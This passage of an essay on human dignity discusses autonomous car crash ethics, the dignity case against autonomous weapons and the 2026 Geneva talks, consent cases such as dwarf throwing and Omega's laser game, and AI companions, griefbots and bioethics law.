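Another possible argument is that engineers merely distribute risk. A state that sets the speed limit in towns at 50 km/h rather than 30 knows that more people will die, yet few people would say it treats the dead as objects. But a speed limit does not direct a car at anyone. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick discusses a lottery that selects people for lethal medical experiments. Even if the research saved so many lives that everyone's risk of an early death fell, the lottery would be wrong, because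 doctors would eventually have to seize a particular person. Frick proposes judging each later step of such a plan separately.

By that standard the swerve looks suspect, if it counts as a step. Having a machine take the step instead of a human being doesn't remove the need to judge it, though an engineer might argue that it does. Otherwise, the German government could have made the Aviation Security Act constitutional by letting a computer fire the missile.

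The example also depends on all four people being equally likely to be the one beside the path. The car hits the people in its path if it keeps its course and the person beside the path if it swerves, so swerving reduces a person's risk only if they are beside the path less than half the time. If one of the four sells newspapers at the kerb and is the person beside the path 70% of the time, while each of the others is there 10% of the time, swerving raises the seller's chance of being hit from 30% to 70%.

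| | Car keeps its course | Car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the newspaper seller | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Risk to each of the other three | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected number of people hit | 3 | 1 |

Swerving still saves two people on average, but it more than doubles the seller's risk. A defender can reply that newspaper sellers also cross roads, and that over a lifetime in traffic this seller may also gain from cars that minimise casualties. That may be true, but the more situations the defender has to add before each person benefits, the more the argument resembles a claim that society as a whole benefits, and absolute protection rules out that justification. The commission's rule that those in traffic may not sacrifice the uninvolved protects people in the seller's position.

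So the advance benefit is not enough by itself to overcome the 2006 judgment. It helps where everyone actually runs the same risks and the car endangers somebody whatever it does. A cautious manufacturer can avoid the question by programming the car to brake as hard as possible and to swerve only into space that its sensors show to be empty. With this programming, in rare crashes the car will hit three people when it could have hit one.

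Engineers cannot avoid distributing smaller risks in this way, because a car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger et al., 2023) presents a planner that estimates the probability and severity of a collision for each road user on every path the car could take. It scores each path by the total risk, how unequally the risk falls on different people, and the position of whoever is worst off. Somebody still has to decide how much each of these counts, and the only guidance in section 1e is that personal characteristics are ruled out.

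### The dignity argument against autonomous weapons

Unlike a car, an autonomous weapon may be doing exactly what its makers intended when it kills someone. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The weapon is still autonomous if a human set the parameters of the target beforehand. For example, a drone might circle over a bridge for six hours and attack anyone its software identifies as carrying a rifle.

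Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected to such weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council and in later essays. The philosopher Peter Asaro had made a related case in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every human being has dignity, including an enemy soldier whom the law of war allows others to kill.
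2. Killing someone is compatible with their dignity only if a person who understands what a human life is worth has decided that the killing is necessary, and answers for it.
3. Software does not understand what a human life is worth and cannot answer for anything.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks someone, no human being has made that decision about that person.
5. The weapon's use therefore violates the dignity of the person it kills.

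Heyns accepted that a machine might one day distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do, but thought the dignity objection to autonomous weapons would still stand. He was mainly concerned with the people under attack, who have nobody to appeal to and no hope of mercy. Asaro focused on the people who hold the authority to kill. He compared their decision to a criminal trial, where justice requires human beings to weigh the evidence, and argued that they may not delegate that decision to a machine.

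The claim about software is less obvious now than when it was made. Target-recognition systems then compared shapes and heat signatures with stored patterns, which nobody would have called deliberation. A current language model can set out the case for and against a strike, including the chance that the target will surrender. People disagree about whether this means it understands what a death is. The point about responsibility is less affected by this change, because no court can hold the model accountable for its answer.

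### Is an algorithm worse than a shell?

In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that from the victims' point of view it makes no difference whether a missile comes from a manned aircraft or an autonomous one. He also complains that people use the word "dignity" for whatever they find morally repugnant. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but finds that other weapons do so too. She advises opponents of autonomous weapons to draw on several kinds of objection instead of relying on dignity alone.

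Artillery poses a problem for Heyns and Asaro's argument. Gunners fire at map coordinates twenty kilometres away, and nobody considers whether the particular cook or driver there has to die. If dignity requires a decision about each individual, much of the shelling of the past century violated it. The law of war lets commanders attack enemy soldiers as a group and has never required a decision about each one.

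Humans can also make these decisions with little thought. In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, Ulgen cites studies of remote drone pilots who became morally disengaged and less inhibited about killing, and discusses automation bias, the tendency to prefer a machine's answer to one's own judgement. Ulgen concludes that technology can erode the human agency on which dignity depends. The same evidence counts against relying on human approval as a simple remedy, since a soldier who approves each of a machine's suggestions after a few seconds formally decides on every target but hardly considers them.

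Defenders of the dignity argument reply that artillery is different because an officer who orders a barrage knows the place and time, and can call it off if an observer reports a white flag. The officer who launches the drone over the bridge knows only a target profile, which the drone may apply five hours later to someone nobody had in mind. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. A drone that searches for ten minutes above a column of tanks leaves less to chance than shells fired into a wood at night. The reply is therefore a much stronger objection to weapons that roam widely or for a long time than to autonomy as such.

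Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, looks instead at what the choice of weapon expresses. Sending machines to kill people may convey that the enemy are vermin, to be exterminated without a thought. German law contains a similar idea, since the majority in the 1970 wiretapping case asked whether the treatment expressed contempt. But what an act expresses depends partly on convention. If armies come to use such weapons routinely, soldiers may stop seeing them as an insult, and it would be odd if the violation disappeared for that reason.

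Pointing out that other weapons are just as bad is also a weak defence of autonomous weapons. Someone could accept Sharkey's comparison and conclude that shells are worse than lawyers have assumed. The comparison has more force in a treaty negotiation, because negotiators have to define what a ban covers. Anti-personnel mines show the difficulty. The dignity argument applies to them almost perfectly, since the victim sets off the mine and nobody decides who dies. Yet most of the world's states banned these mines in 1997 mainly because the mines go on killing and maiming civilians long after a war has ended.

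### The drone over the bridge

The 2006 judgment provides a way to apply the object formula that depends less on the machine's internal workings. A judge would ask, as with the hijackers, whether the person being targeted is responsible for the danger and can still avert the shot.

If a soldier walks onto the bridge with a rifle, the drone attacks because of something the soldier is doing, which by this reasoning counts against a violation. If the soldier drops the rifle and raises both hands, the law of war forbids an attack, and the answer then depends on whether the drone can detect the surrender. If it cannot, the soldier is in much the same position as the passengers, unable to affect whether they live. If it reliably can, the object formula gives little ground for objecting, even though no human has looked at the soldier. A shepherd whose staff the software mistakes for a rifle is worse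 off, since the shepherd has nothing to surrender and may not know of any danger.

On this analysis, a developer would be asked to prove that the weapon recognises surrender and breaks off the attack. This requirement is narrower than what Heyns and Asaro wanted, and engineers can test it.

The analogy has limits. The Court confined its reasoning to deployments outside a state of war, so it applies most directly to the police. A German police force that let an armed robot decide on its own whether to shoot a hostage-taker would have to satisfy the dignity guarantee in full. In war, soldiers may lawfully kill enemies who are asleep and can do nothing to avert the attack. Applied unchanged, the test would rule out much ordinary warfare as well as the drone.

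If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as soldiers do in the same battles, civilians who died because an army refused to use them would also have a grievance. If dignity is protected absolutely, no number of civilian lives could justify violating a soldier's dignity. But this assumes that killing a soldier with an autonomous weapon violates that soldier's dignity, which is disputed.

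### The Red Cross and the Martens clause

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed limits that avoid the question of how much deliberation dignity demands. Its working paper of August 2026 recommended a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" (ICRC, 2026). The remaining ones could target only objects that are military by nature. A tank is always military, but a school becomes a military objective only if, say, troops move in, and software would have to interpret the situation to detect that.

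Under this proposal, the drone over the bridge would be illegal and a drone that hunts tanks would not. A lawyer can apply that rule without a theory of dignity. But it fits the dignity argument less well, because tanks have crews. If a machine's decision to kill a rifleman violates his dignity, it is not obvious why the same decision is acceptable when the victim is inside a tank. The better justification is probably the practical one that tanks are easier to recognise than fighters, who can be mistaken for civilians such as shepherds.

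Campaigners also appeal to the Martens clause, which covers cases that no treaty regulates and is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the version in the GGE on LAWS's draft, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". In *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch (2018) argues that fully autonomous weapons conflict with both humanity and public conscience, because machines cannot feel compassion or respect human dignity, and because much of the public, along with many governments and experts, opposes such weapons.

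Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On an ambitious reading, a weapon that offends humanity or public conscience is unlawful for that reason alone. On a modest reading, the clause only means that conduct is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in international law. Since the clause was not enough to establish such a ban, it is unlikely to outlaw a drone. There is also no agreed way to measure public conscience, and opinion polls and the conduct of states support different conclusions.

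### The Geneva talks after November 2026

A ban would therefore need a treaty. The EU AI Act contains no such ban because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. In 2023 the parties asked the convention's expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By September 2026 more than seventy states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's work. According to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026), the group finished that work on the night of 4 September.

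The draft of December 2025 does not contain the word "dignity". It would ban the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires, which adds little to existing law. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for "due regard for ethical considerations". It also says that states should restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that would rule out using them against people, but "should" makes it a recommendation, and its stated purpose is to protect civilians, not soldiers.

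The draft addresses Asaro's concern about responsibility better than Heyns's concern about the target. Under the draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and weapons must operate under a responsible chain of command. A commander could satisfy this by answering for the whole mission, without considering any particular person the weapon kills. Even the draft's language on control is contested. A UN transcript records Turkey's understanding that this language creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control over a weapon.

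Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the treaty's review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, launch negotiations on binding rules, but the proposal failed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but a single objection can block it under the consensus rule.

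The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

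For now, no treaty specifically forbids a state from building the drone over the bridge. Under the existing law of war, the state's lawyers have to ask whether the weapon can distinguish fighters from civilians and recognise surrender. States that want a ban could negotiate one outside the Convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines. They would not need the consent of the United States or Russia, but the ban would not bind either country unless it joined.

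## When dignity overrides a person's own consent

The aircraft judgment left open whether a passenger's real consent would have mattered. Other courts have held that dignity can justify banning an activity even when everyone taking part wants it, including in cases about a nightclub and a laser-game hall.

### Empowerment and constraint

Beyleveld and Brownsword (2001), in *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw*, distinguish two conceptions of dignity that lie behind such disputes. Dignity as empowerment protects a person's own choices against others. It bases human rights on the intrinsic dignity of human beings and equates that dignity with autonomy. Dignity as constraint limits what people may do or consent to, even where no one objects. It covers several duty-based views, which may come from religion, moral philosophy or a community's shared values.

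The two conceptions usually lead to the same conclusion when the person objects, but to opposite conclusions when the person consents. Supporters of both would condemn the security guard who searched a boy in front of a crowd. But if a dying patient asks a doctor to end her life, a supporter of empowerment will think that refusing her slights her dignity, while a supporter of constraint may think that helping her does. Courts have used dignity in both ways. McCrudden's examples include a South African judgment that relied on dignity to strike down laws against sodomy and a French one that relied on it to stop a show.

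Kant's rule can support either side, because it rests on self-government but also limits how people may treat themselves. Beyleveld and Brownsword mainly favour empowerment, though they base rights on human agents' vulnerability as well as their autonomy.

### Morsang-sur-Orge and Wackenheim

In July 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began working for a company called Fun Production. He wore padding like an American football player's and let nightclub customers throw him onto an air bed. On 25 October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned a show planned for that day.

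Wackenheim and the company sued and won. The administrative court in Versailles held that even if the show violated dignity, the mayor could not ban it without a special local reason. In a parallel case from Aix-en-Provence, the court in Marseille found no violation of dignity.

In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'Etat, reversed the Versailles judgment, and it reversed the Marseille one on the same day. French mayors may act to protect public order, and the court held that public order includes respect for human dignity. It found that the show's very purpose violated dignity, because the show used a disabled person as a projectile and presented him to the audience as disabled. This was so even though he was willing, paid and protected from injury. Freedom to work and trade did not make a ban unlawful, because nothing less could prevent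 the violation.

The judgment is only a few paragraphs long, and its fullest defence is the advisory opinion that Patrick Frydman, a member of the court, gave before the decision. Frydman (1995), in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, described customers, many of them drunk, picking Wackenheim up by a handle as if he were a suitcase. He thought this differed from a circus's human cannonball act because the spectators did the throwing themselves and the advertising made clear that Wackenheim's dwarfism, not just his low weight, was the attraction. Frydman thought the show conveyed that some people are second-rate and that others may treat them accordingly.

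Wackenheim then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He argued that France had no other work for people with dwarfism and that the ban was an affront to his dignity, since "dignity consists in having a job". The Committee ruled against him in *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002). It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public order and that this aim could include considerations of dignity.

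The Committee ruled only on discrimination and declared Wackenheim's other claims inadmissible, including the one about private life. It held that France had an objective reason to apply the ban only to people with dwarfism, because nobody else could be thrown. That is doubtful, since a strong customer could presumably throw a small adult without dwarfism a metre or two. France conceded that throwing people of ordinary size would raise a very different discussion. From the standpoint of empowerment, the ban denied Wackenheim the freedom to sell a stunt that a taller performer might be free to sell. The Committee did not decide whether that violated his dignity.

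### Omega and the laser game

In 1994 a German company, Omega, opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn. Players carried laser devices shaped like sub-machine guns and fired at sensors, some fixed in the corridors and some on other players' jackets. That September the city prohibited games in which players shot at each other and so "played at killing", and set a fine of 10,000 marks for each one played.

The German courts upheld the order. According to the judgment that Trüe reprints in *Introduction to EU Law*, the Federal Administrative Court found that such a game violated dignity because it could awaken or strengthen in a player an attitude that denies each person's right to respect. The court did not think that anyone had degraded an opponent. It added that nobody can waive dignity for entertainment.

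This goes further than the French judgment, which at least involved an identifiable person whom others treated as a projectile. In Bonn, all the players shot at one another on equal terms. Nobody was the object of the game, which makes the object formula hard to apply.

Omega's equipment came from a British company that sold the game lawfully in the United Kingdom, so Omega also argued that the ban restricted the freedom to provide services across borders. The German court asked the European Court of Justice whether a member state may restrict that freedom based on a conception of dignity that other states do not share.

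The European Court of Justice held in October 2004 that respect for dignity is a general principle of EU law, and that a state may rely on it as a matter of public policy, but only where something that society regards as fundamental is really and seriously threatened. The court added that states need not share one conception of how to protect dignity. It found Bonn's order proportionate because the order banned only the part of the game that involved shooting at people.

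The European Court of Justice's independent adviser had recommended the same result, but she warned in the *Opinion of Advocate General Stix-Hackl in Case C-36/02* (2004) that a state cannot escape EU law merely by citing its own constitution, because EU law would then differ from country to country.

The German and European courts in *Omega* agreed on the result and differed mainly on method, although Baudoin presents the case as a clash between German and European interpretations of dignity. The German judges thought dignity so fundamental that they did not need to consider whether the ban was proportionate, while the European judges did consider it. For AI companies, the case means that a service that is lawful in one member state may still be banned in another on grounds of dignity, unless EU legislation has already settled the matter.

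### Why consent might not count

Frydman's opinion contains most of an argument for overriding consent. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Every human being has equal worth, which nobody can sell or give up.
2. Some treatment denies that worth through what it does or conveys, whatever the person treated thinks of it.
3. Consent therefore does not remove the denial.
4. If the treatment singles a person out for some trait, it also demeans others who share the trait and have not consented.
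5. The state has a duty to protect people from such denials.
6. The state may therefore ban the treatment even if the person wants it.

Frydman supported the third step by pointing out that someone who assaults a willing victim still commits a crime. He also thought that payment made things worse, because dignity should stay outside commerce. Neither point holds generally. Consent makes it lawful for a surgeon to cut a patient, and most people who do unpleasant work do it for money.

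The argument depends mostly on its second step. If a bus driver's reasons for driving help to show that passengers do not treat the driver merely as a means, Wackenheim's reasons should have counted too. A supporter of constraint can reply that some treatment is degrading whatever the person's reasons, as when someone agrees to become a slave. But a slave loses the power to make any further choices, and Wackenheim kept that power because he could resign.

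The company and Wackenheim also objected that the mayor was protecting a man against himself. Frydman answered that the law does this whenever it requires seat belts or motorcycle helmets. The comparison is weak, because those laws prevent injuries and the court assumed that Wackenheim was physically safe. The ban replaced Wackenheim's judgement about his own dignity with the mayor's, although Wackenheim had at least as good a claim to be heard on that subject.

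The fourth step answers the charge of paternalism better because it justifies the ban as protecting other people. France's national association of people of short stature had condemned the shows, and Frydman thought it would be shocking to put one man's advantage above the humiliation of a whole community. But if the ban rests on harm to others, a court ought to ask whether the shows lead people to treat others with dwarfism worse. Frydman cited protests and public reactions, which are some evidence of humiliation but not of worse treatment.

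Wackenheim's lawyer saw a return to "moral order", in which mayors become censors and the majority's taste is treated as principle. Frydman took the danger seriously. In 1924 the same court had let a mayor ban a boxing match as brutal and contrary to "moral hygiene". Frydman also observed that people a century earlier had probably found erotic shows more shocking than freak shows, and that the opposite was now true.

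Even so, he trusted the courts to keep the concept narrow. Broadcasters had applied a similar clause in a 1986 law without much trouble, and mayors were using their power to ban immoral films less and less often. These are reasons to expect restraint, but they do not help a judge distinguish a violation of dignity from something the judge merely dislikes. In *Omega*, the city invoked the values prevailing in public opinion in its order.

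Baudoin reports that in 2008 France's Veil Committee on the constitution's preamble preferred "equal dignity" to "human dignity" because it thought "equal dignity" would better balance individual autonomy against the state's power to set limits. That wording might help because it suggests asking whether an activity ranks some people below others. Dwarf throwing arguably does, because its appeal depends on who is thrown, but the laser game does not, because any player can shoot any other.

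The objection about livelihood is the hardest to dismiss. Wackenheim had been lonely and unemployed before he joined the troupe, where he earned 20,000 francs a month, about €3,000. The interior minister had urged prefects to ban the shows, and Wackenheim remarked that the minister would struggle to find him another job because the police had a minimum height. Frydman found this morally awkward but held that an absolute concept cannot give way to individual circumstances. The company stopped the shows after the judgment, and Wackenheim was unemployed again. The Universal Declaration gave him some support because it connects dignity with fair pay. A state that bans someone's job to protect dignity has a stronger case if it also helps them find another.

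### A worker paid to accept emotion tracking

Suppose a call centre offers €100 a month to employees who let software infer their moods from their voices. A supporter of dignity as empowerment would ask whether employees can refuse without penalty, understand what the software records and can change their minds later. Even if the contract covers all three points, consent is unreliable here because, if nine of ten colleagues accept, the manager may wonder whether the tenth has something to hide.

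A supporter of constraint might argue that a person's feelings are not for sale, even when the employee has clearly consented. On Frydman's reasoning, the €100 payment would make the violation of dignity worse.

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and makes no exception for consent. This looks like dignity as constraint, which limits a person's own choices. But dignity as empowerment, which protects those choices, can justify the same rule, because a legislature may decide that it cannot reliably tell free consent from pressure in a workplace. The employee may still use the software on herself at home, which suggests that lawmakers were worried about the employer's power rather than the tracking itself.

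### An adult attached to a companion chatbot

A 45-year-old man who lives alone talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every evening. He knows it is software and prefers it to dating. Dignity as empowerment protects this choice, including from relatives and officials who find it sad. It also limits what the company may do. If the chatbot pleads with him to stay whenever he tries to log off, the company is working against the capacity to choose that his consent depends on.

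Treating dignity as a constraint on what people may consent to can lead to different conclusions. Some supporters of this view would say that a company degrades people by selling them a simulation of love, or that a dignified life requires relationships in which the other party can refuse. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have invoked dignity both for and against sex robots, which may respect the sexual lives of disabled people but offend the dignity of women. The paper recommends naming the more specific concern, such as autonomy or objectification.

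The reasoning in *Omega* could also apply if the man spends his evenings humiliating a chatbot that plays a submissive woman. No human being is the victim, but the German court found the violation in the player's attitude, so its reasoning does not require a human victim. Extending that reasoning to private conversations would be a large step, because the court dealt with a commercial game that people played against each other. It would also require evidence that cruelty to software changes how people treat each other.

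Legislators have mostly avoided the question by starting with children. In October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law banning the sale to children of chatbots that pretend to be "their friend or more" (Stanciuc, *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, 2026). The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) reports that chatbots must verify users' ages and restrict some features for those under 18. Both conceptions of dignity can accept this, because the law often gives a child's consent less weight than an adult's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in US states in 2026, so other states may go further.

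China's rules also cover adults. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes measures, in force since 15 July 2026, that apply to services offering continuing emotional interaction but not to customer-service bots. Providers must act against addiction and give extra protection to minors and elderly users. Regulators justified the measures by citing the risks of dependency, psychological harm and exploitation. A supporter of empowerment could accept rules against addiction on those grounds, as long as the 45-year-old may keep his companion once the company stops trying to make him addicted.

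### A chatbot that imitates a dead relative

Startups now build chatbots from the emails, photos and voice recordings of people who have died, as CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026) reports. Consent is more complicated here because two people are involved, so a widow may agree to talk to an imitation of her husband, but she cannot consent to the imitation on his behalf.

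If he left permission, empowerment favours letting her go ahead. If he refused, it gives a reason to stop her, at least if a person's choices still count after death. Most people leave no instructions, so a rule requiring prior permission would prevent most of these chatbots. A rule presuming permission would resemble the fiction that the Constitutional Court rejected in the passengers' case.

German law gives the dead some protection. In 1971, in a dispute over Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, whose main character resembled a dead actor, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state's duty to protect dignity does not end at death. A chatbot that imitated a dead husband might violate that protection if it made him insult his children or advertise a product he despised, even if his widow enjoyed it. An affectionate and accurate imitation is much less likely to violate it.

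However, simulations of the dead can be inaccurate. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a Fudan University study of 26 people who had talked to simulations of their dead for at least a month. One woman showed the chatbot a photograph, and it replied with a story about her grandmother, a windy day and a scarf. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the day or the chatbot had made it up. The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm mnemonic distortion. Errors do not necessarily spoil the comfort, since *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports that emotional fit may matter more than perfect accuracy in making such chatbots feel real.

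A mourner who cannot tell which statements come from the dead person's own messages and which are invented has consented to something different from what she is getting. The empowerment view of dignity can therefore justify regulation without relying on the dignity of the dead. The law could, for instance, require providers to label the statements that come from those messages. Labels would not resolve the objection from the constraint view, which is that the living are using the dead person as a puppet.

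The puppet objection is strongest when the words have consequences for someone else. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) covers a Harvard panel that included Stacey Wales, whose family used an AI version of her late brother to deliver a statement in court. A judge who hears such a statement learns what the family believes the brother would have said, which is useful but is not his testimony.

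In December 2025, Chinese regulators proposed a much blunter rule. It would bar companies from offering elderly users services that simulate their relatives, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. A 40-year-old widow could still talk to an imitation of her husband, but a 75-year-old widow could not. The rule may protect some people from fraud and confusion, but it gives a competent older woman's consent less weight than a younger woman's, which is hard to reconcile with the equal worth of persons.

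### Synthetic nude images made with consent

If a model licenses her likeness to a company that generates nude images of her, her consent is decisive under the empowerment view of dignity, as long as the company keeps to what she agreed. If she agreed only to solo nudes and the company generates a sex scene, it violates her dignity just as much as if she had never consented.

Some supporters of constraint object to the sale itself, but Frydman did not, at least for live shows. He wrote that erotic and pornographic performances, however crude, do not strictly speaking violate human dignity. Recent legislation also depends on consent. The AI Act's new ban covers systems that make intimate images without consent, and the US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an adult without consent, including AI-generated ones.

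A person's consent may not protect an AI system from restriction if its images demean a group. Suppose Wackenheim had licensed his likeness for an app in which users throw a lifelike copy of him across a virtual nightclub. He would face no physical risk and could earn his living from home. But the Conseil d'Etat had already held in 1995 that his safety and his consent made no difference, so it could still object that users were paying to see a man with dwarfism treated as a projectile.

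## Bioethics law: from a principle to a list of forbidden acts

The operators of the dwarf-throwing shows and the laser game had already opened for business when they learned that their activities violated human dignity. In the 1990s, lawmakers tried to settle such questions in advance for new genetic and reproductive technologies. They established a general duty to respect dignity and then prohibited specific acts.

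### The French laws of 1994

The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif au respect du corps humain* (1994), the final text of France's law on respect for the human body, added a broad statement to the Civil Code. Under Article 16, the law ensures the primacy of the person, forbids any violation of the person's dignity and guarantees respect for the human being from the beginning of life. Article 16 alone would leave judges to decide whether it prohibits surrogacy or the sale of a kidney, but the next nine articles settle both questions. Article 16-7 makes surrogacy agreements void, and Article 16-6 forbids paying people for parts or products of their bodies. Article 16-4 bans eugenic practices that aim to organise the selection of persons. It also bans genetic changes meant to alter a person's descendants, though it leaves room for research on genetic diseases.

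Under the same law, buying an organ or creating embryos in the laboratory for research carried up to seven years in prison and a fine of 700,000 francs (about €107,000). Eugenic selection carried twenty years. The offence of buying an organ covers the buyer and any broker, but not a person who sells their own kidney. As in Wackenheim's case, the seller's consent does not make the sale lawful, but the people who face prison are those who would exploit the seller's need for money.

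A law can name a forbidden act and still be vague about what it covers. The *Circulaire du 19 janvier 1995* (1995), official guidance on the new offences reprinted by the Paris hospital group AP-HP, explains that the eugenics offence targets a general enterprise of "improving" the human race, not gene therapy for hereditary disease. The 1994 laws also let doctors test embryos for an incurable genetic disease that a couple is likely to pass on. A couple who decline to implant an affected embryo are therefore practising a lawful form of selection, but a ministry that forced every couple to reject affected embryos would be committing a crime.

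The ban's meaning is less clear if millions of parents freely make the same choice. In a 2009 study quoted by a witness at the Assemblée nationale, the Conseil d'Etat thought eugenics could result from a deliberate state policy contrary to dignity, but also from the converging decisions of individual parents. A prosecutor would struggle to find anyone who had "organised" those parents' decisions.

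### The constitutional judges defer to parliament

Before the laws took effect, 68 deputies challenged parts of them. They argued that embryos have a right to life, and that parliament could not let doctors choose which embryos to implant or stop storing unwanted ones after five years. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld every provision in *94-343/344 DC* (1994), the decision that made dignity a constitutional principle in France. It noted that parliament had not considered the principle of respect for life from its beginning applicable to embryos fertilised in vitro, and declined to question that view because it lacks parliament's power of decision. It also found no constitutional principle that protects humanity's genetic inheritance from embryo selection.

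The judges held that the principles in the laws, such as the rule against trading in the human body, "help to secure" dignity. On this view, the list is a means of protecting dignity, and parliament can choose other means. It did so in 2013, when it replaced a ban on embryo research, which had allowed exceptions, with a system of conditional permits. Deputies again argued that this violated dignity. AP-HP's *Décision du Conseil constitutionnel n°2013-674 du 1er août 2013* (2013) records that the judges rejected their argument.

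The same constitutional principle thus allowed both a ban and its repeal. A lawyer advising a laboratory had to read the statute but could largely ignore the constitution. In *Bioéthique* (1994), the law professor Bertrand Mathieu expressed disappointment with some aspects of the 1994 decision. Franck Laffaille, another public lawyer, observes that dignity keeps recurring in French bioethics law without providing a key to interpreting it. These reactions are understandable, but people disagree deeply about embryos, and one advantage of deferring to parliament is that it can correct its own mistakes.

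### The Oviedo Convention and its cloning protocol

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used the same technique in its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, a treaty signed in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. Article 1 commits states to protect the dignity and identity of all human beings, and later articles restrict or ban specific acts. Article 13 allows changes to a person's genome only for medical purposes and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. Article 18 bans creating embryos for research, and Article 21 provides that the human body and its parts must not, as such, give rise to financial gain. States may limit some of the Convention's rights for reasons such as public health, but the rules on descendants and financial gain are absolute, as dignity is for German judges.

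The rule against financial gain has been widely accepted. Feuillet and Orfali (2022), who compared about twenty countries, describe this rule and respect for dignity as the two principles that have become essential to protecting the body. Other prohibitions divided states that would all have signed a declaration in favour of dignity. Britain, which lets scientists create embryos for research under licence, never signed the Convention. Germany didn't sign it either, and critics there thought it too permissive about research on people who cannot consent.

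In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. By January 1998 the Council of Europe had a protocol ready that prohibits any intervention "seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being". In the preamble, the drafters objected to the "instrumentalisation" of human beings, an objection close to the German object formula. They defined "genetically identical" as sharing the same nuclear genes. Without that definition, someone could have argued that the ban did not cover Dolly-style clones, which usually get the small amount of DNA outside the nucleus from the egg donor and so are not quite identical to the original.

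They left "human being" undefined, however, so each state can decide whether the ban covers a cloned embryo that nobody intends to implant. The Netherlands declared that it took the term to mean only someone who has been born. France chose clearer words when it amended Article 16-4 in 2004. According to Légifrance's *Code civil*, the article now also bans interventions aimed at the birth of a child genetically identical to another person. Because that wording covers only cloning meant to produce a child, cloning for research needed a separate rule.

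### A list in patent law

The EU came to the subject through the internal market. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 98/44/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), usually called the Biotechnology Directive, requires member states to grant patents on biotechnological inventions. Article 6(1) excludes inventions whose commercial exploitation would offend against *ordre public* (public order) or morality. Article 6(2) then lists four exclusions:

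- processes for cloning human beings
- processes for modifying the germ line genetic identity of human beings, meaning the genes they pass on
- uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes
- genetic changes to animals that are likely to make them suffer without substantial medical benefit.

This measure is weaker than the French one. A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention but does not entitle the holder to use it (recital 14). Refusing a patent on a cloning process therefore makes cloning less profitable but does not make it illegal.

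The list is also open, because the words "in particular" introduce its four items. Recital 38 calls it illustrative and adds that other processes that offend against dignity are "obviously" excluded too, such as making chimeras from the early cells of humans and animals. The patent office therefore still has to decide what dignity requires when a process is not on the list.

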